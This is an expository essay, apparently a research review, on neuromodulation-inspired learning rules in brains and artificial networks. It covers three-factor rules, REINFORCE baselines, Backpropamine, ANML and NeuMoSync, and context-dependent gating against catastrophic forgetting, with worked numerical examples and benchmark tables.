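In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) examined how dopamine affects neurons in the nucleus accumbens as an animal learns. Mice smelled two odours. After one odour, light activated dopamine axons on 75% of trials, at a strength matched to the effect of a drop of water. Nothing followed the other odour. Over training, neurons with D1 receptors responded increasingly strongly to the odour that preceded dopamine (seven mice), but neurons with D2 receptors did not (six mice). The dopamine itself did not make the D1 neurons respond, so the change was probably due to learning.

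A three-factor rule predicts this result if the odour leaves traces at the active synapses, although Campbell and colleagues did not observe such traces. After training, the dopamine neurons also responded to the odour, and their activity dipped when the expected stimulation did not arrive. These learned signals were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. The artificial stimulation was brief and confined to one side of the brain, and it may have lacked something that accompanies a natural reward.

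The team also activated the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began, settled slightly below its normal level as the stimulation continued, and dipped when the stimulation stopped. The prediction error δ behaves the same way if the D1 neurons represent value and the discount factor γ is below 1. Campbell and colleagues estimated from the dopamine neurons' responses that γ was 0.53 per second. They suggest that γ depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition in the pathway from D1 neurons to dopamine neurons. Doya's proposal that serotonin sets γ could still be correct if serotonin shifts that balance, but the experiments did not test this.

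### Why such a rule can increase reward

In 1992 the computer scientist Ronald Williams proved that a family of learning rules he named REINFORCE changes weights in the direction that increases average reward. The argument is easiest to follow for a single unit with one input x and one weight w. The unit fires (y = 1) with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) and otherwise stays silent (y = 0). The reward is R₁ if it fires and R₀ if it doesn't.

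1. The average reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀.
2. A small increase in w raises p by p(1 − p)x times that increase. The average reward therefore has a slope, or gradient, of p(1 − p)x(R₁ − R₀), and the learner should move w up this slope.
3. The unit can't calculate the slope on a single trial, because it sees either R₁ or R₀ and never both. It instead changes its weight by Δw = αR(y − p)x, where R is the reward it received.
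4. With probability p, the unit fires and the change is αR₁(1 − p)x. With probability 1 − p, it stays silent and the change is −αR₀px. The average of the two is αp(1 − p)x(R₁ − R₀), exactly α times the slope.

Suppose p is 0.5, x is 1, and firing brings a reward of 1 while not firing brings none. The weight rises by 0.5α on half the trials and stays the same on the others. The average rise is 0.25α, which is α times the slope of 0.25.

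The rule has the three-factor form, with reward as the third factor and (y − p)x as a Hebbian term that uses only the difference between the unit's actual firing, y, and its expected firing, p. When reward comes after many steps, the unit sums (y − p)x over those steps. If this sum decays over time, it is an eligibility trace. The method depends on random variation in the unit's firing, so a unit that almost always fires learns very slowly.

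### The cost of sharing one number

The proof also covers a network in which many units with random outputs receive the same reward, because the other units are effectively part of each unit's environment. The average change is still correct for every weight, but the changes on individual trials are much noisier because each unit's reward also depends on the other units' random outputs.

For example, a learner might have 101 of these units, each of which adds 1 to the reward when it fires. Every unit has p = 0.5 and x = 1, and the rule subtracts the average reward of 50.5. Every weight should rise by 0.25α, but on any one trial the random firing of each of the other 100 units adds or subtracts 0.25α. These effects partly cancel but leave a typical error of 2.5α, ten times the correct change, so a given weight moves in the right direction on only 54% of trials. The learner must average about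 100 trials to reduce the noise to the size of the correct change. With 10,001 units, it must average about 10,000.

If each unit received only its own contribution to the reward, its weight would rise by exactly 0.25α every time. One shared number contains too little information to separate these contributions. The learner can compensate with a smaller learning rate, but this slows learning. Frémaux and Gerstner report that rules based on the covariance between reward and activity typically need thousands of trials.

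### Subtracting the expected reward

The simplest improvement is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. In REINFORCE, this doesn't alter the average weight change, because y − p averages zero, but it can greatly reduce the noise. Suppose a single unit receives a reward of 10 for firing and 9 for staying silent, again with p = 0.5 and x = 1. Without a baseline, its weight changes by +5α or −4.5α, for an average of 0.25α. With a baseline of 9.5, the weight changes by +0.25α in both cases.

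Rules based on spike timing need the right baseline for a more basic reason. Their Hebbian term H usually doesn't average zero, so its average matters as well as its relation to reward. From Frémaux and Gerstner's analysis, the average weight change is

covariance of R and H + (average R − b) × average H

Only the covariance between reward and H reflects whether the activity helps to earn reward. Suppose the covariance is 0.02, H averages 0.2 and reward averages 0.5. Without a baseline, the other term in the sum is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so ordinary Hebbian learning contributes five times as much as the covariance. A baseline of 0.4 reduces that term to 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.02, which is still as large as the covariance, and only a baseline equal to the average reward of 0.5 removes it.

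A running average of past rewards can supply this baseline if the animal has one task to learn. It fails if the animal alternates between tasks with different rewards. Suppose an easy task gives an average reward of 0.9, a hard one gives 0.3, and the shared baseline is 0.6. Synapses active in the easy task then tend to strengthen and those active in the hard task tend to weaken, regardless of what the animal does. The learner needs a separate baseline for each task, so some part of it must recognise which task it is doing.

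The reward prediction error δ solves this by comparing each outcome with the value of the current state. Rules that use δ as the third factor can learn within a few trials, according to Frémaux and Gerstner, but only if the input neurons already provide a useful representation of the situation, which the rules do not create themselves.

Developers of language models also use task-specific baselines. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1 generates a group of answers to each question, and the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The algorithm therefore judges an answer to an easy question against other answers to that question, rather than against an average that includes harder questions.

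A baseline removes the predictable part of the reward but not the noise from other units. The example with 101 units already included a perfect baseline, and the noise in its changes was still ten times as large as the signal.

### Different signals for different neurons

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, avoids most of this noise by calculating each unit's effect on the error. It starts with the errors at the output and passes them backwards through the network, multiplying them by the weights. Gerstner and colleagues point out that backpropagation's weight changes can also take the three-factor form, with a different value of M for each unit. Backpropagation therefore lies at one end of a range, where each unit has its own third factor, and a broadcast reward lies at the other, where all units share a single number.

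Guillaume Bellec and colleagues took an intermediate position with e-prop, a learning rule for recurrent networks of spiking units published in 2020. Ordinary backpropagation trains such a network by storing its activity at every time step and then working backwards from the end, which a brain has no obvious way to do. E-prop instead updates a trace at each synapse as the network runs, using only the history of the two units the synapse connects. Each unit also receives its own learning signal, a sum of the current output errors weighted either by the unit's connections to the outputs or by fixed random values.

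E-prop is an approximation because it ignores a spike's indirect effects on later errors through other units. Bellec and colleagues tested it on recognising speech sounds and on a task where the network had to count cues and remember the result over a delay. On speech, it performed almost as well as backpropagation through time. A version driven by reward learned to play the Atari game Pong. Even this version combined the reward prediction error with signals specific to each unit, so its success is evidence for the usefulness of traces rather than for a single broadcast signal.

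In 2021, Yuhan Helena Liu and colleagues tried to recover some of the missing indirect effects. Gene-expression data suggested that neurons in the cortex signal to their neighbours through peptides, in patterns that depend on cell type. In their model, each neuron secretes a modulator that reflects its contribution to the outcome, and neighbouring neurons respond with a strength determined by the two cell types. With two cell types, a network of 1,000 neurons needs only four signal strengths, one for each ordered pair of types, instead of the million it would need if every ordered pair of neurons had its own.

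Liu and colleagues tested the rule on producing a target pattern, comparing two cues across a delay, and accumulating evidence. The rule learned more efficiently than a version without the modulators, but less well than backpropagation through time. The results suggest that even coarse differences between signals can help. There is some evidence that dopamine differs between regions, and these differences could similarly reduce noise if they reflected each region's contribution.

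Another option is to assign credit to fewer units. *Exploring Neuromodulation for Dynamic Learning* (Daram, Yanguas-Gil and Kudithipudi, 2020) describes ModNet, a network modelled on the part of the insect brain that learns about smells. Random, fixed connections spread the input over a large hidden layer, and the output errors control Hebbian changes only in the final layer. ModNet learned standard image-classification tasks in two passes through the data. Because the earlier connections never changed, it didn't need to trace errors through several layers, but it also couldn't learn better features for a harder task.

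### Three-factor rules and backpropagation today

Etter (2025) reports in *The brain as a blueprint* that backpropagation remains the state of the art for training artificial networks, but considers it unlikely that global error signals are the main source of credit assignment in the brain. A broadcast dopamine signal might instead switch plasticity on and set its direction, while feedback connections and local inhibitory neurons supply the detail. The example of the 101 units shows why the broadcast signal could not supply that detail itself.

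The methods that come closest to backpropagation in Etter's survey all give units more information than a single reward. In feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random connections, and the forward weights adapt until those errors become useful. In sign symmetry, the feedback connections share only the sign of the forward weights. Networks trained this way have in some cases approached backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo dataset. These results weaken the objection that backpropagation is a poor model of the brain because it needs feedback connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, but they don't support learning from a single broadcast number.

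Reinforcement learning for language models combines the two approaches. Each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, much as in REINFORCE. Backpropagation then calculates how every weight affected the probability of each word. The individual units don't act at random, so the noise comes mainly from the random choice of words and doesn't automatically grow with the number of weights. This is a large part of why a single reward can train a network with billions of weights, while a purely broadcast rule struggles with far fewer.

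Three-factor rules have a clearer practical advantage on neuromorphic chips, which imitate spiking neurons in hardware and usually have little memory. Backpropagation through time must store the activity of every unit at every step, so 1,000 units running for 10,000 steps produce ten million numbers. If every unit connects to every other, a rule with one trace per synapse stores about a million numbers, no matter how long the network runs. But for sequences shorter than 1,000 steps, the traces in this network take up more memory than the stored activity.

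Charlotte Frenkel and Giacomo Indiveri reduced this overhead further in ReckOn, a 2022 chip that learns with a simplified form of e-prop. Learning added only 0.8% to the memory the chip needed to run its network, and training used less than 150 microwatts. They demonstrated it on navigation, gesture recognition and spotting spoken keywords, all small tasks by the standards of current AI. Etter still describes neuromorphic hardware as an emerging technology. Its most plausible near-term use is in devices that adapt to one user or place, where low power and continuous learning matter more than reaching the accuracy of a large network trained by backpropagation.

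## Networks that learn when to change their own weights

In most three-factor rules, the designer chooses what the third factor represents, such as reward or the prediction error δ. In another design, part of the network produces the signal, and evolution or training determines when it is high. The network then learns when to change its weights as well as what to store in them.

### Evolved modulators

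In 2008 Andrea Soltoggio and colleagues used simulated evolution to build networks from two kinds of neuron. Standard neurons excite or inhibit their targets, while modulatory neurons raise or lower the plasticity of their targets' connections. The networks had to learn where to find reward in T-shaped mazes, and those that could evolve modulatory neurons learned better than those that couldn't. But evolution finds improvements by random trial, and *Backpropamine* (Miconi, Rawal and colleagues, 2020) reports that the networks designed this way have had only hundreds of connections.

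Evolving only a small controller can still influence a large network. In *Neuromodulated Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Wilson, Cussat-Blanc and colleagues placed copies of one evolved controller at every layer of an image classifier. After each batch of images, each copy receives the position and size of its layer and the next, together with the average and spread of their weights and gradients. It then sets its layer's learning rate and momentum (the share of the last weight change that carries over into the next). A second version sets the four constants of the Adam optimiser instead.

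The controllers evolved on 20 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They also worked over 50 passes and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On the two larger of three test networks, they gave higher test accuracy than the ordinary optimisers. On the smallest, the Adam version fitted the CIFAR-100 training images less well than ordinary Adam. Extra weights can't explain the gains, because the classifiers were the same size. But ordinary optimisers use the same settings in every layer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adjusting the settings over time from the effect of giving each layer its own.

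### Backpropamine: a trained third factor

Miconi and colleagues trained the modulatory signal by gradient descent. They started from an earlier design in which each connection has a fixed part, w, and a plastic part, P:

effective weight = w + kP

new P = clip(P + α × pre × post)

P starts each episode at zero and follows the Hebbian rule, with "clip" keeping it between −1 and 1. The coefficient k, which each connection has for itself, determines how much P can matter. Backpropamine replaces the constant α with M, a number that the network outputs at every time step:

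new P = clip(P + M × pre × post)

Suppose w is 0.2, k is 0.5, P is 0 and both neurons have an activity of 0.8. If M is 0.5, P rises to 0.32 and the effective weight to 0.36. If M is −0.5, the effective weight falls to 0.04, and if M is 0, it stays at 0.2. After the episode, backpropagation calculates how a slightly different M at each step would have affected the later results. It then adjusts the weights that produce M, along with w and k. A second version multiplies M by an eligibility trace instead of current activity.

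In the first test, each episode began with four new random patterns, one of which was the target. On each trial the network saw two of them in turn and had to report whether the target was among them, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It had about 15 trials to work out which pattern was the target. Networks with M learned to do this, but networks with unmodulated plasticity and ordinary recurrent networks did not. The second test was a maze with a reward at a hidden location that changed between episodes. Networks with M collected more reward than those with unmodulated plasticity.

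Extra parameters probably don't explain the first result. The network had 200 recurrent neurons and 40,000 plastic connections, and producing M takes only about 200 more weights. The benefit probably comes from the sign and timing of M, since plain Hebbian learning reinforces right and wrong answers alike.

The third test was predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Miconi and colleagues used LSTMs, recurrent networks with gated memory units, and shrank the layers of the plastic versions so that every model had 4.8 million parameters. Over 16 runs each, the plain LSTM averaged 104.26, the plastic version 103.80 and the version with M 102.65. Adding eligibility traces gave 102.48, which was not a statistically significant improvement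 over M alone. In a model with 24.2 million parameters, plasticity and M together lowered perplexity from 62.48 to 61.44.

Both gains are small, about 1.7%, but hard to attribute to model size. The plastic LSTM already had a separately trained learning rate for each plastic connection. The modulated one had a trained multiplier for each connection and one M for each layer, so the main difference was that its rates could change from word to word. These experiments don't show whether transformers, which have since replaced LSTMs in most language models, would also benefit.

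Daram and colleagues also combined a modulatory trace with backpropagation. Their network distinguished five handwritten characters with 98.8% accuracy after seeing one example of each, using a twentieth as many trainable parameters as leading models. Those models differed in other ways too, so the result shows that a modulated network can be small, but not that modulation is the reason.

### ANML: choosing which weights learn

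A network that learns one task after another tends to lose earlier skills as it acquires new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If a modulator allowed only some weights to change during each task, the others would keep what the network had stored in them. In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) argue that the modulator also needs to control the network's activity. Even if separate parts of a network learned to play chess and ride a bicycle, the network would do both badly if both parts sent commands to the muscles at once.

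ANML has two networks that receive the same image. The prediction network classifies the image. The modulatory network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each unit that feeds the prediction network's last layer, and multiplies the unit's activity by that number.

Gating activity in this way also gates learning. Backpropagation changes each weight in the last layer in proportion to the activity that reaches it. If a unit with an activity of 2 has a gate of 0.05, it passes on 0.1, and for a given error its outgoing weights change a twentieth as much as they would with the gate fully open. The corrections sent back through the unit to earlier layers shrink by the same factor.

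Beaulieu and colleagues trained the gates on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, in a repeated cycle:

1. Train a copy of the prediction network on 20 images of one character, with one weight update per image. The modulatory network stays fixed.
2. Measure the error on those 20 images and on 64 images drawn at random from all the training characters.
3. Backpropagate that error through all 20 updates, and adjust the modulatory network and the prediction network's starting weights.

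The second step penalises both slow learning and forgetting. After 20,000 cycles, the system had to learn up to 600 new characters one after another, from 15 images of each, with five more held back for testing. Learning all 600 took 9,000 updates, without returning to an earlier character. Beaulieu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on this test, where the previous best method had handled 200 characters. An earlier method with randomly chosen gates had handled up to 500 classes, but it needed the task's identity as an input, which ANML infers from the image.

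The 600 characters were new, but they came from the same collection as the 963 used to train the gates. The system had therefore practised on very similar problems and had learned specifically how to learn handwritten characters.

### Loss of plasticity and NeuMoSync

Networks trained on a long series of tasks can also gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting because a network can keep its old skills and still be unable to learn more. One cause is dormant units. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its input becomes negative for every image, small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so backpropagation doesn't adjust them and the unit never recovers. Other causes include saturated units, whose output barely responds to their input, and changes in the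 curvature of the error as a function of the weights.

Existing remedies mostly repair the damage or make it less likely. Continual Backprop resets units that have stopped being useful, and ReDo resets dormant ones. L2Init pulls weights back towards their starting values. CReLU gives each unit two outputs of opposite sign, so one usually stays active.

Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, instead added a controller that adjusts every neuron while the network learns. The controller receives the current image and a short description of each neuron, made up of its position, a running average of its activity and four trained numbers. The system also keeps a slow copy of the main network, which moves 0.1% of the way towards the current weights at each update. For each neuron, the controller outputs four numbers:

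- a multiplier s for the neuron's current weights
- a multiplier c for its weights in the slow copy
- the slope of its response when its total input is negative
- an offset added to its output

Suppose a neuron's current weights give it a total input of −2 and its slow weights give 1. With s = 1, c = 0, a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs and an offset of 0.05, its output is −0.15. With s = 0.2 and c = 1, its input becomes 0.6 and its output 0.65. The multiplier s also affects learning, because backpropagation scales the changes to the current weights by s. At s = 0.2, those weights contribute a fifth as much to the input as they do at s = 1, and they change a fifth as much for the same error at the neuron.

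Unlike ANML, NeuMoSync does not need prior training on similar tasks. Ordinary backpropagation trains the controller and the main network together, and neither receives a signal when a task ends. The table gives the average final accuracy, in per cent, for NeuMoSync and for the best plasticity-preserving method in the same comparison.

| Benchmark | What changes between tasks | NeuMoSync | Best plasticity method | ANML |
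|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label CIFAR-10 | Images and their arbitrary labels | 64.7 | 38.2 | 14.3 |
| Random-label MNIST | Images and their arbitrary labels | 58.7 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| Shuffled CIFAR-10 | Which label goes with which class | 92.8 | 90.1 | 30.4 |
| Permuted MNIST | Order of the pixels | 74.4 | 69.4 | 47.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Five new classes | 78.7 | 72.5 | 80.1 |
| Split Tiny ImageNet | Two new classes | 86.4 | 84.3 | 88.2 |

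NeuMoSync's advantage is largest where the network has to memorise arbitrary labels. ANML did slightly better than NeuMoSync on the two benchmarks that introduce new classes of object, which are also the most like the one ANML was designed for. Razavi Rohani and colleagues gave ANML 1,000 rounds of advance training, compared with 20,000 in the original work, so its low scores on the other benchmarks may be partly due to shorter training.

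NeuMoSync doesn't aim mainly to prevent forgetting. With 4,000 stored examples to rehearse, it kept 19% accuracy on earlier CIFAR-100 tasks, compared with 7% for rehearsal alone. A method that learns a mask for each task kept 25%, but while learning the last quarter of the tasks, it reached only 50% accuracy on them, compared with 96% for NeuMoSync.

### Modulation or extra parameters?

NeuMoSync's controller adds 5 to 8% to the parameters of the small networks. If this extra capacity explained its results, it should also help a network that has just started learning. Razavi Rohani and colleagues checked this by measuring average accuracy over the first fifth of training on each task. On random-label CIFAR-10, NeuMoSync averaged 10.7% when it started each task from scratch, below the 11.8 to 12.1% of four other methods. When it had learned earlier tasks, it averaged 16.1%, compared with 14.4%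 for the best of the others. Its advantage therefore depends on having learned earlier tasks, though this measure covers only early training.

The labels in one random-label task contain no information about those in the next, so the network must have carried over something else. Razavi Rohani and colleagues suggest that it learned how to memorise. It may also have learned features that distinguish one photograph from another, since every task uses photographs from the same collection.

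Results from larger networks also count against the capacity explanation. With ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, NeuMoSync had 11.27 million parameters and the unmodified network had 11.23 million. NeuMoSync outperformed a version of ResNet-18 in which each unit learned its own negative slope, even though that version had 22.47 million parameters.

However, these counts cover only the trained parameters and leave out the slow copy, which roughly doubles the number of weights the system stores and uses. The controller also takes time to run. One pass through the modulated ResNet-18 took 202 milliseconds, compared with 86 for the plain one. A fully fair comparison would give the other methods the same memory and computing time.

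The team ran several ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time, to help locate the benefit. Removing s did the most damage and removing the offset the least. Removing c made the network lose plasticity, although the slow copy was there mainly to carry knowledge between tasks. In the most informative test, the team removed the controller and let each neuron learn its own four numbers, so the numbers no longer depended on the image or on the other neurons. Performance fell sharply, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come just from having more adjustable neurons.

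The type of controller also mattered. With the standard controller, a small transformer that applies the same trained function to every neuron, the network averaged 64.7% on random-label CIFAR-10. A simpler convolutional controller that also shared its weights across neurons reached 63.3%, but one without this sharing reached only 47.5%. A vision transformer that classified the images directly, with no main network to modulate, averaged 60.4% over all the tasks but only 47.2% over the last tenth, where NeuMoSync rose to 69.3%. Using a transformer could therefore explain much of NeuMoSync's lead over the other methods in the table, but not its lasting plasticity.

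### How global are the signals?

These designs all claim inspiration from neuromodulation, but they send very different amounts of information.

| Design | Numbers sent | What they reach | How often they change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, first version | Four per layer | All the layer's weights and biases | Every batch of images |
| Backpropamine, pattern task | One | 40,000 connections | Every time step |
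| Backpropamine, smaller language model | One per layer | About 40,000 connections per layer | Every word |
| ANML | One per gated unit | The units feeding the last layer | Every image |
| NeuMoSync, small CIFAR-10 network | 840 | 210 neurons with about 318,000 weights | Every image |

The evolved controllers come closest to meeting all four marks of a global state signal. In the largest network in that study, 32 numbers govern learning across eight layers with weights, one of which has about 17 million weights. The 32 numbers stay fixed for a whole batch, while activity changes with every image, and they affect only how the network learns.

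Backpropamine has three of the marks. A single number reaches every plastic connection and changes only the plasticity, but it can change as fast as the activity it acts on. In the language model, each connection multiplies M by its own trained constant, much as cells with different receptors respond differently to the same chemical. In preliminary tests on that model, Miconi and colleagues found that a single M for the whole network and a separate M for every unit both did worse than one M per layer.

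ANML's gates are better described as targeted control, because they reach only one layer, there is one for each unit being gated, and they change with every image. NeuMoSync has wide reach, but it sends four different numbers to each neuron. Because its controller receives the image, it could in principle use the offsets of the output neurons to pass on the answer, which would be content rather than state. Removing the offsets has only a small effect, which suggests that this isn't why NeuMoSync works, though the multipliers could also carry some content.

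Part of NeuMoSync's signal behaves like a global state. When the task changed and errors jumped, the average size of s dropped across the network, which temporarily reduced the influence of the current weights. A single number could produce this shared drop, but not the split that also appeared between neurons with large values of s and neurons with values near zero.

### A proposal for artificial neurotransmitters

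In *Position Paper*, Li, Milling and colleagues (2026) propose building global and local signals into the same network. A base network would do the task, and a modulator network would send it learning-rate multipliers, gains, plasticity gates or a temperature for its attention. Local signals would act on particular weights or routes, while global ones would affect learning throughout the system.

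A long table in the proposal matches brain chemicals with machine learning techniques. It links dopamine to δ and serotonin to the discount factor γ, as Doya did, but puts acetylcholine and noradrenaline together under the control of attention. It also covers glutamate and GABA, which mainly excite and inhibit neurons and so aren't neuromodulators in the usual sense. Some matches are loose, such as the one between serotonin and gradient clipping, which limits the size of weight changes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that clipping works only during training and doesn't respond to the environment.

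Their most clearly global signal is a weight for the importance of each task. The network would minimise the sum of its errors on all tasks, each multiplied by that task's weight. If two tasks have errors of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.1 and 1, the total is 1.2, and the first task changes the network a tenth as much as it would at full weight. These task weights meet the four marks as long as there are few tasks and their importance changes slowly. But a modulator can't learn them just by minimising the total, because setting every weight to zero would bring the total to zero. The designer would have to rule that out, for example by fixing the sum of the weights, or train the modulator on a separate measure of success, as Beaulieu and colleagues did when they tested for forgetting after each round of learning.

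## Context-dependent gating against catastrophic forgetting

ANML and NeuMoSync compute new gates for every image. To prevent catastrophic forgetting, a simpler design switches off a different fixed part of the network for each task, so that later tasks mostly change other weights.

### Why new learning erases old

Suppose a network has two hidden units, and its output is the sum of their activities, each multiplied by a weight. Task A sets both activities to 1 and requires an output of 1. Task B sets the first activity to 1 and the second to 0, and requires an output of −0.5. If both weights start at 0, training on A raises each to 0.5. Training on B then lowers the first weight to −0.5 but doesn't change the second, because the second unit is inactive. The output on A is now −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the network has forgotten task A.

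Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 would solve both tasks, but nothing in B's training pushes the second weight up. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* notes that, in general, weights that solve a new task aren't guaranteed to solve an old one. Alternating between the tasks would find the shared solution. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) notes that mixing the data from all tasks prevents forgetting for this reason, but a learner that trains on its tasks one after another can't do that.

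Gating removes the conflict. If the network silences the first unit during A, training on A sets the second weight to 1 and training on B sets the first to −0.5, so neither task changes the other's weight. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* reports the same effect in a trained network with two tasks. When the tasks alternated, the network learned on its own to use different hidden units for each. When it trained on them in blocks, it forgot the first task unless the researchers set the gates by hand so that each unit was favoured in one task and suppressed in the other.

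### Silencing a random 80%

Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, scaled this up to 100 tasks. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose 784 pixels had been shuffled in a different fixed order. The network had two hidden layers of 2,000 units. For each task, Masse and colleagues chose 80% of the hidden units at random and set their activity to zero during both training and testing.

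Each task therefore uses 400 units per layer. On average, two tasks share 20% × 20% = 4% of the layer, or 80 units, which is a fifth of the units each task uses. They share a smaller fraction of the weights between hidden layers, because a task uses one of these weights only if the units at both ends are active. Each task uses 4% of these weights, and any other task reuses on average only 4% of those.

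This small overlap adds up over a long sequence of tasks. After nine more tasks, 69% of the first task's weights between the hidden layers are still untouched, but after 99 more, only about 2% are. Gating alone should therefore work well for ten tasks and badly for a hundred, which matches the results.

Masse and colleagues compared gating with two methods of weight stabilisation, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI). Both penalise changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for earlier tasks. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over all the tasks learned so far.

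| Method | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 52.5 | 19.1 |
| Gating alone | 97.1 | 61.4 |
| EWC alone | 95.3 | 70.8 |
| SI alone | 97.0 | 82.3 |
| SI, with the task label as an extra input | – | 89.6 |
| SI with gating | – | 95.4 |

EWC with gating also reached 95.4%. After 500 tasks, SI with gating averaged 90.7%, while SI alone had dropped to 54.9%. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), a review, concludes that gating alone can't compete with stabilisation. That is true over 100 tasks, but gating alone did as well as stabilisation over ten.

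Combining gating with stabilisation works better than either alone because each method makes up for the other's weakness. In the two-unit example, a stabiliser that treated the old and new tasks equally would leave the first weight at 0, halfway between 0.5 and −0.5, and both outputs would be wrong by 0.5. With every task, more weights become important, and the penalties for changing them accumulate until the network can't learn properly. Gating slows this down because most weights play no part in any one task. While the network learned the hundredth task, the weights between the hidden layers moved nearly seven times as far with gating as with SI alone (8.54 against 1.26), but the movement weighted by importance was only a sixth as large, because the big changes were to weights that few earlier tasks needed. Stabilisation in turn protects the weights that tasks share.

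Shuffled digits are a relatively easy test. The images are mostly blank, which may make it unusually easy to find and freeze the weights that matter. Masse and colleagues also split the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection into 100 tasks of ten, with the same ten output units standing for different classes each time. A network that learned each task without having to remember the others averaged 56.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 12.3% with SI alone, 28.1% with gating alone, and 50.7% with both. When each class had its own output unit, however, EWC reached 54.9% without any gating of the hidden layers. Much of the forgetting with shared outputs must therefore have come from reusing them. But separate outputs require a unit for every class the network will ever have to recognize.

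### Learned masks

Random gates take no account of how hard a task is or what it has in common with others. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, let the network learn its gates instead. Each unit has a trained number m for each task, and its gate is

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × m))

In each pass through the data, the steepness s starts near zero, so every gate is half open and backpropagation can still adjust m. It then rises to 400, which makes the gates nearly binary by the end of the pass. For example, a gate moves from 0.5 to 0.9997 if m = 0.02, and to 0.0003 if m = −0.02.

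The method then freezes a weight if earlier tasks used the units at both its ends. If they used only one of the units, the weight can change freely, because the other unit is off whenever an old task runs. Opening a gate on an unused unit is penalized, but reusing an old unit is not. This keeps units available for later tasks and favors reusing what the network has already learned.

Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image collections in turn, including faces, traffic signs and house numbers. They scored a network 0 if it did as well as one trained on all the tasks together and −1 if it did no better than chance. With the same number of parameters for every method, learned masks scored −0.06. The next-best method, which gives each task its own column of weights, scored −0.11, EWC scored −0.25 and ordinary training scored −0.66.

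Learning the masks isn't clearly better than choosing them at random. When Masse and colleagues tried Serrà's method on their 100 shuffled-digit tasks, it averaged 93.0% accuracy, above either form of stabilisation alone. Random gates with SI reached 95.8% in the same number of passes through the data, with less computation.

### Gates on dendrites

A cortical neuron receives most of its input on dendrites, branches that can process groups of signals separately before they reach the cell body. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (Iyer, Grewal and colleagues, 2022) uses a simplified version of this structure. Each artificial neuron sums its ordinary inputs and also has several dendritic segments, which receive a separate list of numbers describing the context. The segment that responds most strongly sets a gate between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's activity. After this gating, only the most active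 neurons in the layer stay on.

Suppose two neurons have ordinary inputs of 2 and 1.5, and their segments respond to the current context with −2 and 3. The resulting gates, 0.12 and 0.95, multiply the inputs to give activities of 0.24 and 1.43. If only one neuron can stay on, the second stays on despite its weaker input. In another context the result could reverse. Backpropagation changes only the weights of the neurons that stay on and the segments that set their gates, so different contexts come to use different subnetworks without anyone assigning them.

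On 100 shuffled-digit tasks, the network reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for Masse's gating alone. With SI it reached 91.6%, a little below Masse's 95.4%. But Masse's network received the task label at test time, while this one inferred the context from the image.

Iyer and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks at once, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object. The dendritic network succeeded in 87.5% of attempts and an ordinary network in 76.6%. Both networks received the task's label, which the ordinary network took as an additional input, so the gain came from how the dendritic network used the label. The gap was widest on picking up an object and placing it, at 47.7% against 17.3%. These results are evidence about interference between tasks learned together, which is closely related to forgetting.

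### What if nobody supplies the label?

The main objection to Masse's method is that the experimenter always tells the network which task it faces, and this label helps a lot even without gating. On shuffled digits, adding gating to SI raised accuracy by 13.1 points, but adding only the label raised it by 7.3. On ImageNet with shared outputs, SI's accuracy rose from 12.3% to 42.7% with the label and to 50.7% with gating. Comparisons with methods that receive no label therefore exaggerate the benefit of gating.

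A wrong task label would also lower accuracy. If a network scores 95.4% with the right gates and guesses among ten digits with the wrong ones, mislabeling the task one time in ten would reduce its accuracy to about 87%. Masse and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify the task, an ability they call crucial for real-world use.

Iyer and colleagues infer the context from the statistics of the input. For each task, the network stores the average of the training images as a prototype. At test time, it picks the prototype closest to the current image. One version also trains without task labels. It uses a statistical test to compare each new batch of images with earlier ones and starts a new prototype if they differ too much. Training without task labels lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 94.3% over ten tasks, and from 81.4% to 76.9% over a hundred. Both versions had to infer the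 context at test time, so these figures don't measure any accuracy lost to that inference.

A learner can also use surprise to detect a change of context. In Yu and Dayan's account of noradrenaline, a run of unlikely observations suggests that the situation has changed. Similarly, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* used a separate algorithm to model what its Atari-playing agents saw, and the algorithm started a new model when none of the existing ones fit recent observations well. Giving the agents the true task label instead improved their scores only modestly, though Atari games look very different from one another.

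Learned masks also need a task label, and *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) describes a way to do without one. The method trains each task's part of the network to recognise inputs that don't belong to its task. The system can then compare the parts' responses to an image and answer with the one that fits best, but it has to try every task's mask, so the computation grows with the number of tasks.

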